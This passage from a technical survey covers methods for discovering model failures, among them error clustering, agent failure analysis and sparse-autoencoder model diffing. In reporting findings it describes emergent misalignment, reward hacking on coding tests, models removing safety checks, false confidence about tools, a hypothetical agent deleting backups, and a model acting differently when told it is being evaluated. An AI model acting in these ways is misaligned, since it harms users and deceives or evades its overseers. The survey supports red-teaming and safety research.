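Another advantage of words is that they can describe images outside the test set. Chen and colleagues took known bad combinations of tags and swapped one tag for a similar one. Performance on the new combinations was 7.6% lower than average for image classification and 64.6% lower for object detection.

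Chen and colleagues also used the slices to choose extra training images for ResNet18. Its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 83.2% using images chosen by an earlier attribute-first method and 81.7% using images chosen at random. They didn't include a clustering method in this comparison.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on four datasets with known slices. In one, Waterbirds, most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, so models tend to fail on the exceptions. The paper also tested its own method, CB-SLICE, which works only on concept bottleneck models. These models first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the class from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE clusters a model's errors by the model's scores for the concepts that most affect its answers.

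The table shows the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belonged to the known slice, averaged over the known slices.

| Dataset | Domino, ordinary network | HiBug2, ordinary network | Domino, concept model | HiBug2, concept model | CB-SLICE, concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
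| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Neither Domino nor HiBug2 was consistently better. Domino clearly beat HiBug2 on Waterbirds and MetaShift but lost on digits. On faces, they were almost level for the ordinary network, but Domino was well ahead for the concept model. HiBug2 should have had an advantage here, because Konforti and colleagues gave it the true concept labels instead of tags from a GPT model. But when they looked at all members of each slice, HiBug2's slices for the ordinary network were purer than Domino's on three of the four datasets.

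CB-SLICE did best, but it requires a model trained on a suitable list of concepts. It forms groups from the model's errors and explains them using a vocabulary that comes from people. If the concept behind a failure isn't on the list, it won't appear in the explanation.

Its explanations can still correct an obvious guess about why a model fails. In one slice of Waterbirds, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size", a trait that belongs to a water bird about 94% of the time in this dataset. The obvious guess is that water in the background makes the model mistake land birds for water birds, but it classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

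### From photos to questions

An image classifier usually comes with a fixed set of test photos, but there is no limit to the questions someone can ask a language model. *ProbeLLM* therefore writes its own questions before it groups the failures. Starting from an existing benchmark, it builds a tree in which each node is a question that the model has answered. A "macro" step adds a question on a topic unlike those covered so far, and a "micro" step adds a version of an existing question with a detail changed. A language model with web search and a Python interpreter writes each new question and checks the answer.

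To decide where to grow the tree, ProbeLLM gives each node v below a parent u the score

E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

N counts the questions generated from a node and E counts those that the model got wrong. The first term favours places where the model fails often, and the second favours places that the search has neglected. Suppose that β is 1 and the parent has 12 questions. One branch has produced 5 failures in 10 questions, and the other 0 in 2. Their scores are

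- First branch: 0.5 + √(2.485/10) = 1.00
- Second branch: 0 + √(2.485/2) = 1.11

The search tries the second branch next, even though that branch has shown no failures. In SURF, by contrast, an attribute that drops out of the buffer can't return in the same run.

Ordinary text embeddings mostly reflect the subject, so they would group two wrong answers about chemistry even if one came from an arithmetic mistake and the other from a factual error. Grouping photos doesn't raise this problem. ProbeLLM has GPT-5.2 describe how each answer went wrong, embeds this description together with the question, and clusters the results.

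The language model that names a cluster receives a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs partly address the giraffe problem, because a description that also fits the correctly answered questions is too broad. But they don't measure a performance gap, so the description could still exaggerate how often the tested model fails.

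For Llama-3.1-8B, the failures from existing benchmarks formed 4 clusters averaging 60 failures each, while those from ProbeLLM formed 19 averaging 13. Smaller clusters can give a developer more specific problems to fix. But the clustering left out 37% of the failures as noise for this model and between 32% and 51% for four others. Two earlier methods had higher shares of noise for Llama, at 61% and 77%.

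### Testing an explanation of an agent's failure

An agent's run can contain hundreds of actions, and the same bad outcome can have many causes. If a report is missing, the agent may have failed at the calculation, or finished it but never saved the file. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends ProbeLLM to such cases with a three-stage method.

First, a language model turns a benchmark task into a new test with a working environment, a reference solution and a program that checks the outcome. The program must accept the reference solution and reject an attempt that does nothing. A separate reviewer model then checks the test for shortcuts, missing instructions and leaked answers. When an agent fails an accepted test, a language model describes the mistake, when it happened, what condition triggered it and what the agent should have done.

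Second, it tests the explanation by building "sibling" tasks that keep the supposed trigger but change the setting. If an agent analysed a CSV file and forgot to save the result, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the answer as JSON. The error counts as a habit of the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three.

Most explanations did not hold up this well. Huang and colleagues took 119 to this stage, and 94 had enough siblings to judge. The error recurred often enough to count as a habit in 20 cases, recurred less often in 26 and never recurred in 48. An explanation that fits a single transcript therefore had about a one in five chance of describing a habit. An error that never recurred may still be real, but it seems to depend on details of the original task.

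Third, it groups the failures. ProbeAgent embeds the explanations and links those that are very similar, with a language model deciding the unclear pairs. Links alone would cause trouble, because A may resemble B and B resemble C when A and C have little in common. Each group must therefore also satisfy

d_in − d_out ≥ μ

where d_in is the average similarity within the group and d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any outsider. If a group falls short, ProbeAgent cuts its weakest links until the pieces pass. Without this rule, 505 groups collapsed into 23, and one of them held 650 of the 961 failures.

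A group gets a description only if the description fits every member and none of the 15 most similar failures outside the group. This test is stricter than coherence, since it can reject a phrase like "fails to deliver the work" that fits every member but also most of the similar failures outside the group. Two people then judged 30 failures, each paired with its own group's description and with a similar one from another group. They accepted 90% of the right descriptions and rejected 83% of the wrong ones.

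Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and produced 536 descriptions. In one recurring failure, the agent kept planning a tool call but never made it. In another, the agent passed a customer to a human and then skipped the closing steps that the task required.

The researchers also compared ProbeAgent's groups with a fixed list of eight categories. One category, "incomplete", covered 264 of 961 failures, which ProbeAgent spread over 163 groups. The fixed category is too broad to suggest a repair. But ProbeAgent's groups average fewer than two of these failures each, which is closer to a list of incidents than a set of patterns. Lowering μ to 0.02 merges more groups, but even then only 27 groups in the full collection contained failures from more than one combination of model and software.

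Another check is to compare such groups with lists that experts have already made. Lu and colleagues did this with their categories from agent transcripts, which recovered most of the listed failure modes. This kind of comparison shows how much of what experts already know a method misses. It can't show whether the categories the models added are real, and finding such new categories is the main reason to work bottom-up.

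### Tasks that the same models fail

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models fail them, without embedding any text. Suppose models 1 and 3 fail both an algebra problem and a coding task, while models 2 and 4 pass both. The two tasks look nothing alike, but they have the same signature, (fail, pass, fail, pass), and may require a skill that models 1 and 3 lack.

Saban collected results from 18 models on six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one frontier model failed. Each task's vector consisted mainly of its signature, with a small contribution from an embedding of its text. The tasks formed 25 clusters, 86.7% of which contained tasks from more than one benchmark.

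The clusters overlap a good deal. Their silhouette score, which measures how well clusters separate on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.119. Saban shuffled each model's results across tasks 1,000 times to test whether chance could produce a score this high, and none of the shuffled versions did.

But missing data may have created some of the similarity. Twelve of the models had no results on three of the benchmarks, and 55.2% of the entries were missing. Saban filled each gap with the model's average, so each of those 12 models has the same score on every task from the three benchmarks.

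The groups are still useful for testing a new model on a small number of tasks. Saban rebuilt them without one of the models, then used a small sample of tasks to rank that model's weaknesses. With 50 tasks spread across the groups, the ranking's agreement with the true one was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The advantage disappears with more tests, and at 500 tasks several other sampling methods did better.

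When every model fails a task, its signature doesn't show why. In a second dataset of 363 conversations, the largest cluster contained 162 tasks that all five models failed every time. The models may have failed these tasks for many different reasons, but the signatures are identical. Hodoscope has a similar weakness when every agent cheats in the same way.

### The groups usually reflect another model's view

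Most of these methods start from the tested model's errors but group them in another model's representation space. Domino uses CLIP. ProbeLLM uses a separate text embedding model and error descriptions written by GPT-5.2, and ProbeAgent embeds explanations written by a language model. If CLIP gives two kinds of image nearly the same vector, Domino will struggle to separate them, even if the tested model treats them very differently. Clustering texts by their SAE features has the same limit when the features come from a reader model rather than the tested model.

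The evidence is mixed on whether clustering the tested model's own activations instead would help. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this with the rest of Domino unchanged, and on photographs the trained classifiers' activations scored nearly 15 points lower than CLIP's vectors. PlaneSpot, which also uses the tested model's activations, led to fewer correct descriptions than Domino in the user study, but the difference wasn't significant and the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

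How well a model's activations work seems to depend on the kind of failure. They did much better when the model had learned to rely on an irrelevant attribute, such as the chest drain. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a model which uses an attribute is likely to represent it. When a model fails because it has seen too few examples of something, it may never have learned to represent that thing, in which case there would be little in its activations to cluster. An outside model that represents the difference between the groups can do better.

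For red-teaming, this suggests using the tested model's activations to look for shortcuts it has learned, and an outside embedding to look for what it has failed to learn. However, the tests used image and medical classifiers, and a language model's activations represent far more than a bird classifier's.

### A failure must first count as one

All of these methods also need a way to identify errors. A label is enough for a photo of a giraffe. ProbeLLM accepts only questions whose answers it can verify, which excludes most questions about whether a response is manipulative or dangerous. ProbeAgent analyses a run only if the agent fails the task.

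Suppose someone asks an agent to free up 50 gigabytes on a server, and the agent deletes a colleague's backups. The check measures only free space, so the run passes. Since the run isn't counted as an error, no language model explains it, no sibling task tests it, and no cluster contains it. Grouping errors would also miss the copied fixes in SWE-bench, because they pass the tests.

In 565 of 1,451 rounds of ProbeAgent's test-building, the reviewer found that a draft test would reward a shortcut that skipped the intended work. Running the reference solution and the do-nothing agent had not exposed these flaws, since neither tried a shortcut. ProbeAgent sends such drafts back for repair, which makes the remaining failures more trustworthy but removes the situations in which an agent could have shown that it takes shortcuts.

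Replacing the check with an LLM judge doesn't necessarily help. Saban applied FailureScope to 630 records of attacks on agents. For one class of attack, the judged success rate differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate at which agents actually carried out the attack.

Grouping failures can reveal side effects when the check covers them. One of ProbeAgent's groups contains 11 failures in which an agent left or changed files outside the area where it was supposed to deliver its work. Those runs entered the data only because the check had a rule about stray files. Hodoscope works without such a rule because it maps all of an agent's actions, whether or not the run passed, but a person then has to work out which groups are harmful.

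## Do learned features find differences that a language model reading the outputs misses?

Grouping errors requires knowing which outputs are errors. Model diffing doesn't, and it can compare the outputs of two models or of one model before and after further training. The obvious method is to have a language model read both sets of outputs and describe the differences. The alternative is to run the outputs through a sparse autoencoder and count features, which checks for tens of thousands of concepts without anyone choosing them.

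### The argument for features

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs suit this kind of open-ended search even though they have done badly at other tasks. Two large evaluations from 2025 had led to pessimism about them:

- Kantamneni and colleagues set 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier trained on SAE features did no better than one trained directly on the model's activations, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.
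- Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model, were better at detecting them. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) were also better than SAEs at making a model write about a given concept.

After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

In all these tasks, the researchers name the concept first. This puts an SAE at a disadvantage to a classifier trained directly on the activations, because the SAE's features lose some of the information the activations contain. But the classifier can't find a concept that nobody has named.

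Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher doesn't know it is relevant, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher who asks why people click on headlines knows what surprise is, but may not know that it predicts clicks. If a feature leads the researcher to this hypothesis, they can label the headlines for surprise and test it without the feature. An unreliable feature therefore does less harm here than in detection, where every mistake it makes is a wrong answer.

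As evidence, they cite work by Movva, one of the position paper's two lead authors, and colleagues on headlines and political speeches. Hypotheses from SAE features were statistically significant more often than those from prompting a language model or from older text-analysis methods, and human raters found them more helpful. The position paper doesn't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and it cites newer work where SAEs do better. Still, its distinction was drawn to fit existing results. Model diffing is a good test of that distinction because nobody knows the answer beforehand and a language model can attempt the same task.

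### Counting features in two sets of answers

The method of Jiang and colleagues compares models in four steps:

1. A reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each response, and the SAE gives every feature a strength on every token.
2. For each feature, the method keeps only the highest strength on any token. This is called max-pooling, and it turns a response of any length into one vector.
3. It calculates the share of each model's responses in which a feature is active, and ranks the features by the difference.
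4. A language model writes new labels for the top 200 features and summarises them as at most ten hypotheses. An LLM judge then checks each hypothesis against every response.

To find what is distinctive about one model among several, the method uses

dᵢ = fᵢ(target) − maxₘ fᵢ(m)

where fᵢ is the share of responses with feature i and m runs over the other models. If a feature for clarifying questions is active in 60% of the target's responses and in at most 40% of any other model's, the difference is 20 percentage points.

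Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on data with known differences. One set contained film descriptions of different genres, and the other contained one model's answers in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the known difference and gave a score of 1 for the same concept, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones. Some matches were indirect. For an "organized" tone, one of the top features was about transitions between questions and answers in educational texts.

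They then used the SAE to compare real models and tested it against two baselines in which a language model lists the differences between pairs of responses to the same prompt. One baseline summarises the lists and the other clusters them. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average than the baselines' did, according to the judge. Compared with nine other frontier models, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often, by 20 points, and invited further interaction more often, by 46 points. The method also works on one model under two conditions: when the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to coding problems showed structured thinking more often, by 19 points.

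The baselines used two to eight times as many tokens. The difference is largest when there are many models to compare, because the reader model processes each response only once, whereas the baselines process the responses again for every new comparison.

### Rare combinations

Features have a clearer advantage when the pattern is a rare combination of two things. Jiang and colleagues measure how strongly two features go together with normalised pointwise mutual information:

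NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j))] ÷ (−ln p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both. The value is 1 if the features always occur together and 0 if they are independent. Suppose that 4 texts in 1,000 are in Croatian, 20 contain many emojis, and all 4 Croatian texts are among the 20. Then

NPMI = ln[0.004 / (0.004 × 0.02)] ÷ (−ln 0.004) = 3.91 ÷ 5.52 = 0.71

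so four texts are enough to produce a high score. The method discards pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because nobody needs to be told about them.

To test this, the researchers planted ten texts among 990 ordinary ones. The planted texts combined Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. The SAE method recovered pairs of features that matched these combinations, and because it relies on counting, the order of the texts does not affect its results. A language model that received all 1,000 texts at once found the combinations only some of the time. Its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts, even at a temperature of zero, the setting that removes most randomness.

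The language-model baseline also missed the link between mathematics prompts and "I hope it is correct" in Tülu 3's training data, which the SAE method found. But in real data, an analyst has to read many pairs to find the interesting ones. In internet comments, for instance, features for offensive language occurred with features for race, gender and religion.

The same features can help an analyst search transcripts for what a model does rather than what it talks about. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about corrupted memory, while SAE features returned one that kept repeating a phrase in French.

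### A stronger language-model pipeline

A weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues improved the language-model pipeline and compared it with an adapted version of the SAE method in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). Neel Nanda is an author of both papers.

In the improved pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between two responses to each prompt. The pipeline replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so "A is longer" and "B is longer" go into the same cluster. The language model turns each cluster into one testable sentence, and the pipeline drops any cluster in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.

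Kempf and colleagues also changed the SAE method so that the reader model is given the prompt as well as the response. The meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one. Both pipelines used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 others.

For each test prompt, an LLM judge sees both responses in random order and decides which one fits the hypothesis better, if either does. The judge doesn't know which model the hypothesis names. The verdict J is 1 if the judge picks that model, −1 if it picks the other and 0 if the behaviour is absent or equally present in both. The frequency and accuracy of a hypothesis h over n prompts are

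f(h) = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

acc(h) = (number with J = 1) / (number with J ≠ 0)

The first experiment compared Qwen-2.5-7B with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The language-model pipeline produced the hypothesis that the copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The judge found a difference on 17 of 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%) and picked the fine-tuned copy on all 17 (an accuracy of 100%). If both models had been equally likely to give the worse advice, the chance of this would have been 1 in 2¹⁷, or about 1 in 131,000. The difference is real, but a test with only 50 prompts would have about an 18% chance (0.966⁵⁰) of showing no cases.

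Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one number. An equivalent for this judge is

f(h) × (2 · acc(h) − 1)

which gives 0.1 both to a hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right and to one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The table applies it to five of the hypotheses about Qwen.

| What the fine-tuned copy does more | Pipeline | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined |
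|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| States false or unsupported facts | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Gives bad or harmful advice in a simplified or overconfident way | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
| Uses more pronouns that refer back and promotes aggressive growth strategies | SAE | 82.4% | 3.4% | 0.02 |

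The combined score ranks shorter answers far above dangerous advice. A red team would want the opposite order, but neither frequency nor accuracy measures severity. The SAE's version of the harmful-advice hypothesis applies to five times as many prompts, but it also covers advice that merely goes against common practice.

In another experiment, the researchers compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of a newer one. Both pipelines found that the preview used more tables. The researchers' count confirmed this, with tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. The language-model pipeline described tables that organise information, while the SAE pipeline described the vertical bars and hyphens that produce them. Only the SAE pipeline explicitly reported more mathematical notation, which had risen from 5.2% to 11.1% of responses.

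Overall, the two pipelines had similar accuracy and frequency. The language model's hypotheses were consistently more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them on the data used to generate them. This weakens the claim that features find bigger differences, at least between two models. The rest of Jiang and colleagues' case remains open, because Kempf and colleagues did not test comparisons among many models or rare correlations, and did not measure cost. Both pipelines also use the same language model to write and judge the hypotheses, so they share its blind spots.

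### The assumption that neither pipeline found

The remaining experiment used a copy of Gemma-2-9B that Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned for an earlier study to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither pipeline found this assumption. Both correctly reported that the copy gave shorter and sometimes repetitive answers, which was a side effect of the training.

Kempf and colleagues then checked whether the outputs had shown the behaviour at all. The fine-tuning had worked, since the fine-tuned copy assumed the user was female on questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing this assumption. When the researchers drew 200 responses to each of those 57 prompts from each model, both models assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of responses, with no significant difference between them. A further test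 with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

The judge was unreliable here too. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge decided that only one of them assumed a female user.

Both pipelines found the hidden behaviour in one of the two models known to have one, and neither found it in the other, so these results can't show which pipeline misses less. Kempf and colleagues suggest that prompts aimed at gender might have exposed the assumption, but someone would have to suspect it first to choose them. They also think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

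The SAE pipeline did not have access to Gemma's internal representations, because its activations came from Llama, the model that read Gemma's outputs. If Gemma represented the user as a woman but wrote an answer that would suit anyone, Llama's activations could not reveal that representation. The SAE pipeline is therefore also a black-box method, like the language model it is compared with.

The researchers also compared the probabilities that the two Gemini versions gave to each possible next token. The largest disagreements were mainly about formatting, such as whether to start a heading with hash signs or put it in bold.

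### Features from the model itself

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, compared a model's own features. It investigated emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. The OpenAI study produced the same effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

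The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They applied it to the ordinary GPT-4o and to the fine-tuned versions, and calculated for each feature

Δᵢ = (average strength after fine-tuning) − (average strength before)

over 44 prompts that can draw out misaligned answers. They ranked the features by this increase and tested the top 1,000 by steering. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes:

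x′ = x + αd

where d is the direction and α sets how strongly to push. The researchers kept the ten features that did most to make GPT-4o misaligned while leaving no more than 10% of its answers incoherent. Pushing the other way, with a negative α, reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by having it play such a character. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. These features may explain why training on bad car advice has such wide effects. Training on this advice seems to strengthen a type of character that the model learned from its original data, and that character gives bad advice on other subjects too.

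Someone reading the outputs could report that the model had become malicious, but would have to guess why. The steering test also wouldn't work with a reader model's features, because changing the reader's activations doesn't affect the model under study.

In one version of the comparison, GPT-4o processed the same examples from the training data before and after fine-tuning, and its activations differed. A reader model would have found no difference, because it would compute the same features from the same text.

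*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's responses misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

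### Did the features give an early warning?

Learned features did in one test, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones. Misalignment first appeared in the behavioural test when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature had risen substantially at 5% bad examples (300 of 6,000), when the behavioural score was still 0%.

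This warning came at a lower amount of bad data in separately trained models, so it doesn't show how much notice a developer would get during a single training run. A better behavioural test might also have narrowed the gap, since the score on a test for insecure code rose above its normal level before the broad misalignment score did.

A second case involved reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tasks, such as skipping tests or writing the expected results into the program. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet the toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained on honest answers. In other tests, the model more often gave confident answers to questions that needed tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that stood in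 the way of its goal.

Here the feature pointed to a problem the main test had missed. But steering with it did not increase the false confidence about tools, so the feature may accompany that behaviour without causing it. When the researchers repeated the comparison on the tests that had caught the problem, they found a separate "deception" feature that did increase the false confidence.

After fine-tuning on some human-written datasets, GPT-4o gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned, but the toxic persona feature was barely active. A developer who monitored only this feature would have received no warning. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, because the bad answers appeared mostly when the model had also become incoherent.

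The larger problem is that the researchers knew about emergent misalignment before they looked for its features. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the ranking without the 44 prompts, using only 100 examples from each training dataset. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and three features for sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so an analyst who read the top 100 would have seen all four. Two of the ten features ranked outside the top 1,000.

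The analyst would still have to decide that these four mattered more than the other 96. Steering could help with that only if the analyst already had a behaviour to measure. Wang and colleagues also describe their case as relatively easy. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the change they were looking for was likely to be among the largest. A full training run changes many things at once. They leave open whether the method can find a problem before anyone has seen it in the model's behaviour.

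### Finding what benchmarks leave out

Features can also help a red team decide what to test. Bohacek and colleagues do this with a method called Competency Gaps, which looks for concepts that a model represents but its benchmarks rarely involve. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025), they define the coverage of concept c in benchmark b as

coverage(b, c) = (total strength of c in b) / (average total strength of all concepts in b)

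The method first averages each feature's strength over the tokens of a question, so that long questions don't count for more. If three concepts have totals of 6, 3 and 0, the average total is 3, and dividing by it gives coverage of 2, 1 and 0.

Bohacek and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and ten common benchmarks for facts, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias. They found 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, missing from all ten. Many concerned the assistant itself, such as "The assistant needs to explain its limitations or capabilities". Requests to keep professional boundaries during role-play had some of the lowest coverage. The method also showed that SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, has little on compilers or computer security. None of its twelve software projects is in either area.

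A second formula estimates how well the model does on each concept:

performance(b, c) = Σᵢ mᵢ sᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

where mᵢ is the model's score on question i, from 0 to 1, and sᵢ is the strength of the concept there. If a concept has strength 0.9 in a question the model got wrong and 0.1 in one it got right, its performance is 0.1. Llama's weakest concepts included politely rejecting inappropriate requests, while its strongest included programming and promising to help. But a low figure may only mean that the concept tends to occur in hard questions.

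The method's agreement with existing tools is less impressive than it looks because it flags most of the categories they test. Bohacek and colleagues compared their results with 11 categories from garak, a red-teaming tool that tests models for a fixed list of weaknesses. For Gemma 2 2B, their method flagged all 11, which necessarily included the nine weaknesses garak had found. For Llama, it flagged nine of the 11, including all three that garak had found, but a random choice of nine would include those three about half the time. Against AutoDetect, which uses language models to write and grade test questions, it flagged 115 of 116 categories. It also flagged more than 8,000 concepts outside both tools' categories, far too many for a red team to investigate one by one.

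The list of missing concepts is easier to use, because a tester can write prompts to test each one. The list doesn't depend much on which model's features produce it. Bohacek and colleagues prefer the tested model's own SAE, but when they analysed Llama with Gemma's, the same broad themes appeared. A concept absent from the dictionary can't appear on the list. The Llama dictionary came from Goodfire, which also supplied the one Jiang and colleagues used, so it may have the same gaps in harmful content.

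## Can a pattern found in the activations be put into words?

The missing concepts on that list have names only because a language model had already labelled the features. Every bottom-up search reaches this labelling step, because nobody can write a test for a pattern or tell a developer what to fix until someone has described it. If the description is wrong, the team will test for the wrong thing.

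### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing words fit machine concepts badly. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect the gap to widen as machines overtake people at more tasks. In one of their examples, Schut and colleagues found concepts in the chess program AlphaZero that human players lacked, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world titles.

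Hewitt and his co-authors therefore want researchers to coin new words, because old words bring assumptions with them. When OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". The name makes it easy to forget that what the unit tracks may differ from what people mean by sentiment. New words are also short and easy to combine, as "house" and "boat" are in "houseboat".

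One objection is that a longer description in ordinary language would be enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but reply that it would be cumbersome. Length matters less in red-teaming than in conversation, because a report of a failure can run to a paragraph. Whether ordinary language can capture the concept at all is a harder question for a red team.

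### What the demonstrations show

To teach a model a new word, the researchers add it to the vocabulary and use it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". Each prompt x comes with a response y₁ that shows the concept and a response y₂ that doesn't. Training then solves

min over e of the average of L(x, y₁, y₂)

where e is the vector that represents the new word, and the loss L falls as the model comes to prefer y₁. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

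Researchers taught the model Gemma three new words. One made it follow requests for long answers, which it never did in the same test without the word. Another made its answers more varied. Without that word, Gemma favours 5 and 7 so strongly when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 that 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. The word raised this chance sharply.

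Length and variety already have human names, so these two experiments show only that a new word can control a model. The third word conveyed a concept from the model to people. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst of them. Answers that were "extremely" good in this sense scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. This is a real finding about the model, but it can be stated in ordinary English without the new word.

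A follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, comes closer to testing the general claim. They taught Gemma words for seven concepts and then asked the model what each word meant. Another model condensed the replies into a description, which the researchers put into prompts in place of the word. They scored each word or description by

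(result − usual behaviour) ÷ (training examples − usual behaviour)

For instance, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Its answers usually averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. When the prompt included "Give me a lack answer", its answers averaged 15.8 sentences, so the score is (15.8 − 42.9) ÷ (1.2 − 42.9) = 65%. Few people would read "lack" as a request for brevity, yet it also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

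| Concept | New word | Description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

On average, descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, but single synonyms mostly failed. This counts against the strong form of the claim, although the researchers chose concepts that already had English names.

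A description can also work without being accurate. The one for wrong answers was an instruction to be "completely unhelpful and brief", to reply with random words and to misspell them. It scored higher than the new word, but a tester who read it would think the model had learned to produce gibberish.

The concept with the least obvious description was responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than its usual answer. The new word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples. But the researchers didn't compare the word with a written description, so even this case doesn't show that ordinary language fails.

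### How features get their labels

Feature labels are usually short phrases, so they are closer to the synonyms than to the descriptions. Zhang and Wang (2026) describe how researchers usually check the labels in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. One language model writes a label from sample texts, and a second model uses it to predict the feature's activity on new texts. The label's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

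There are no known correct labels to check these against. According to *DECODE* (2026), different labelling models often contradict each other about the same feature, much as viewers disagreed about what image slices showed.

Some labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs" that actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Another feature had a label about web development, but texts written to fit the label didn't activate it, because it responded to a single programming language, Dart.

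A label can also describe every text that activates a feature and still mislead, because the feature may miss similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated each feature. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts. In a sample of the new texts that failed to activate a feature, human raters judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals. If a "harmful requests" feature had this flaw, a red team that used it to search logs would miss many harmful requests.

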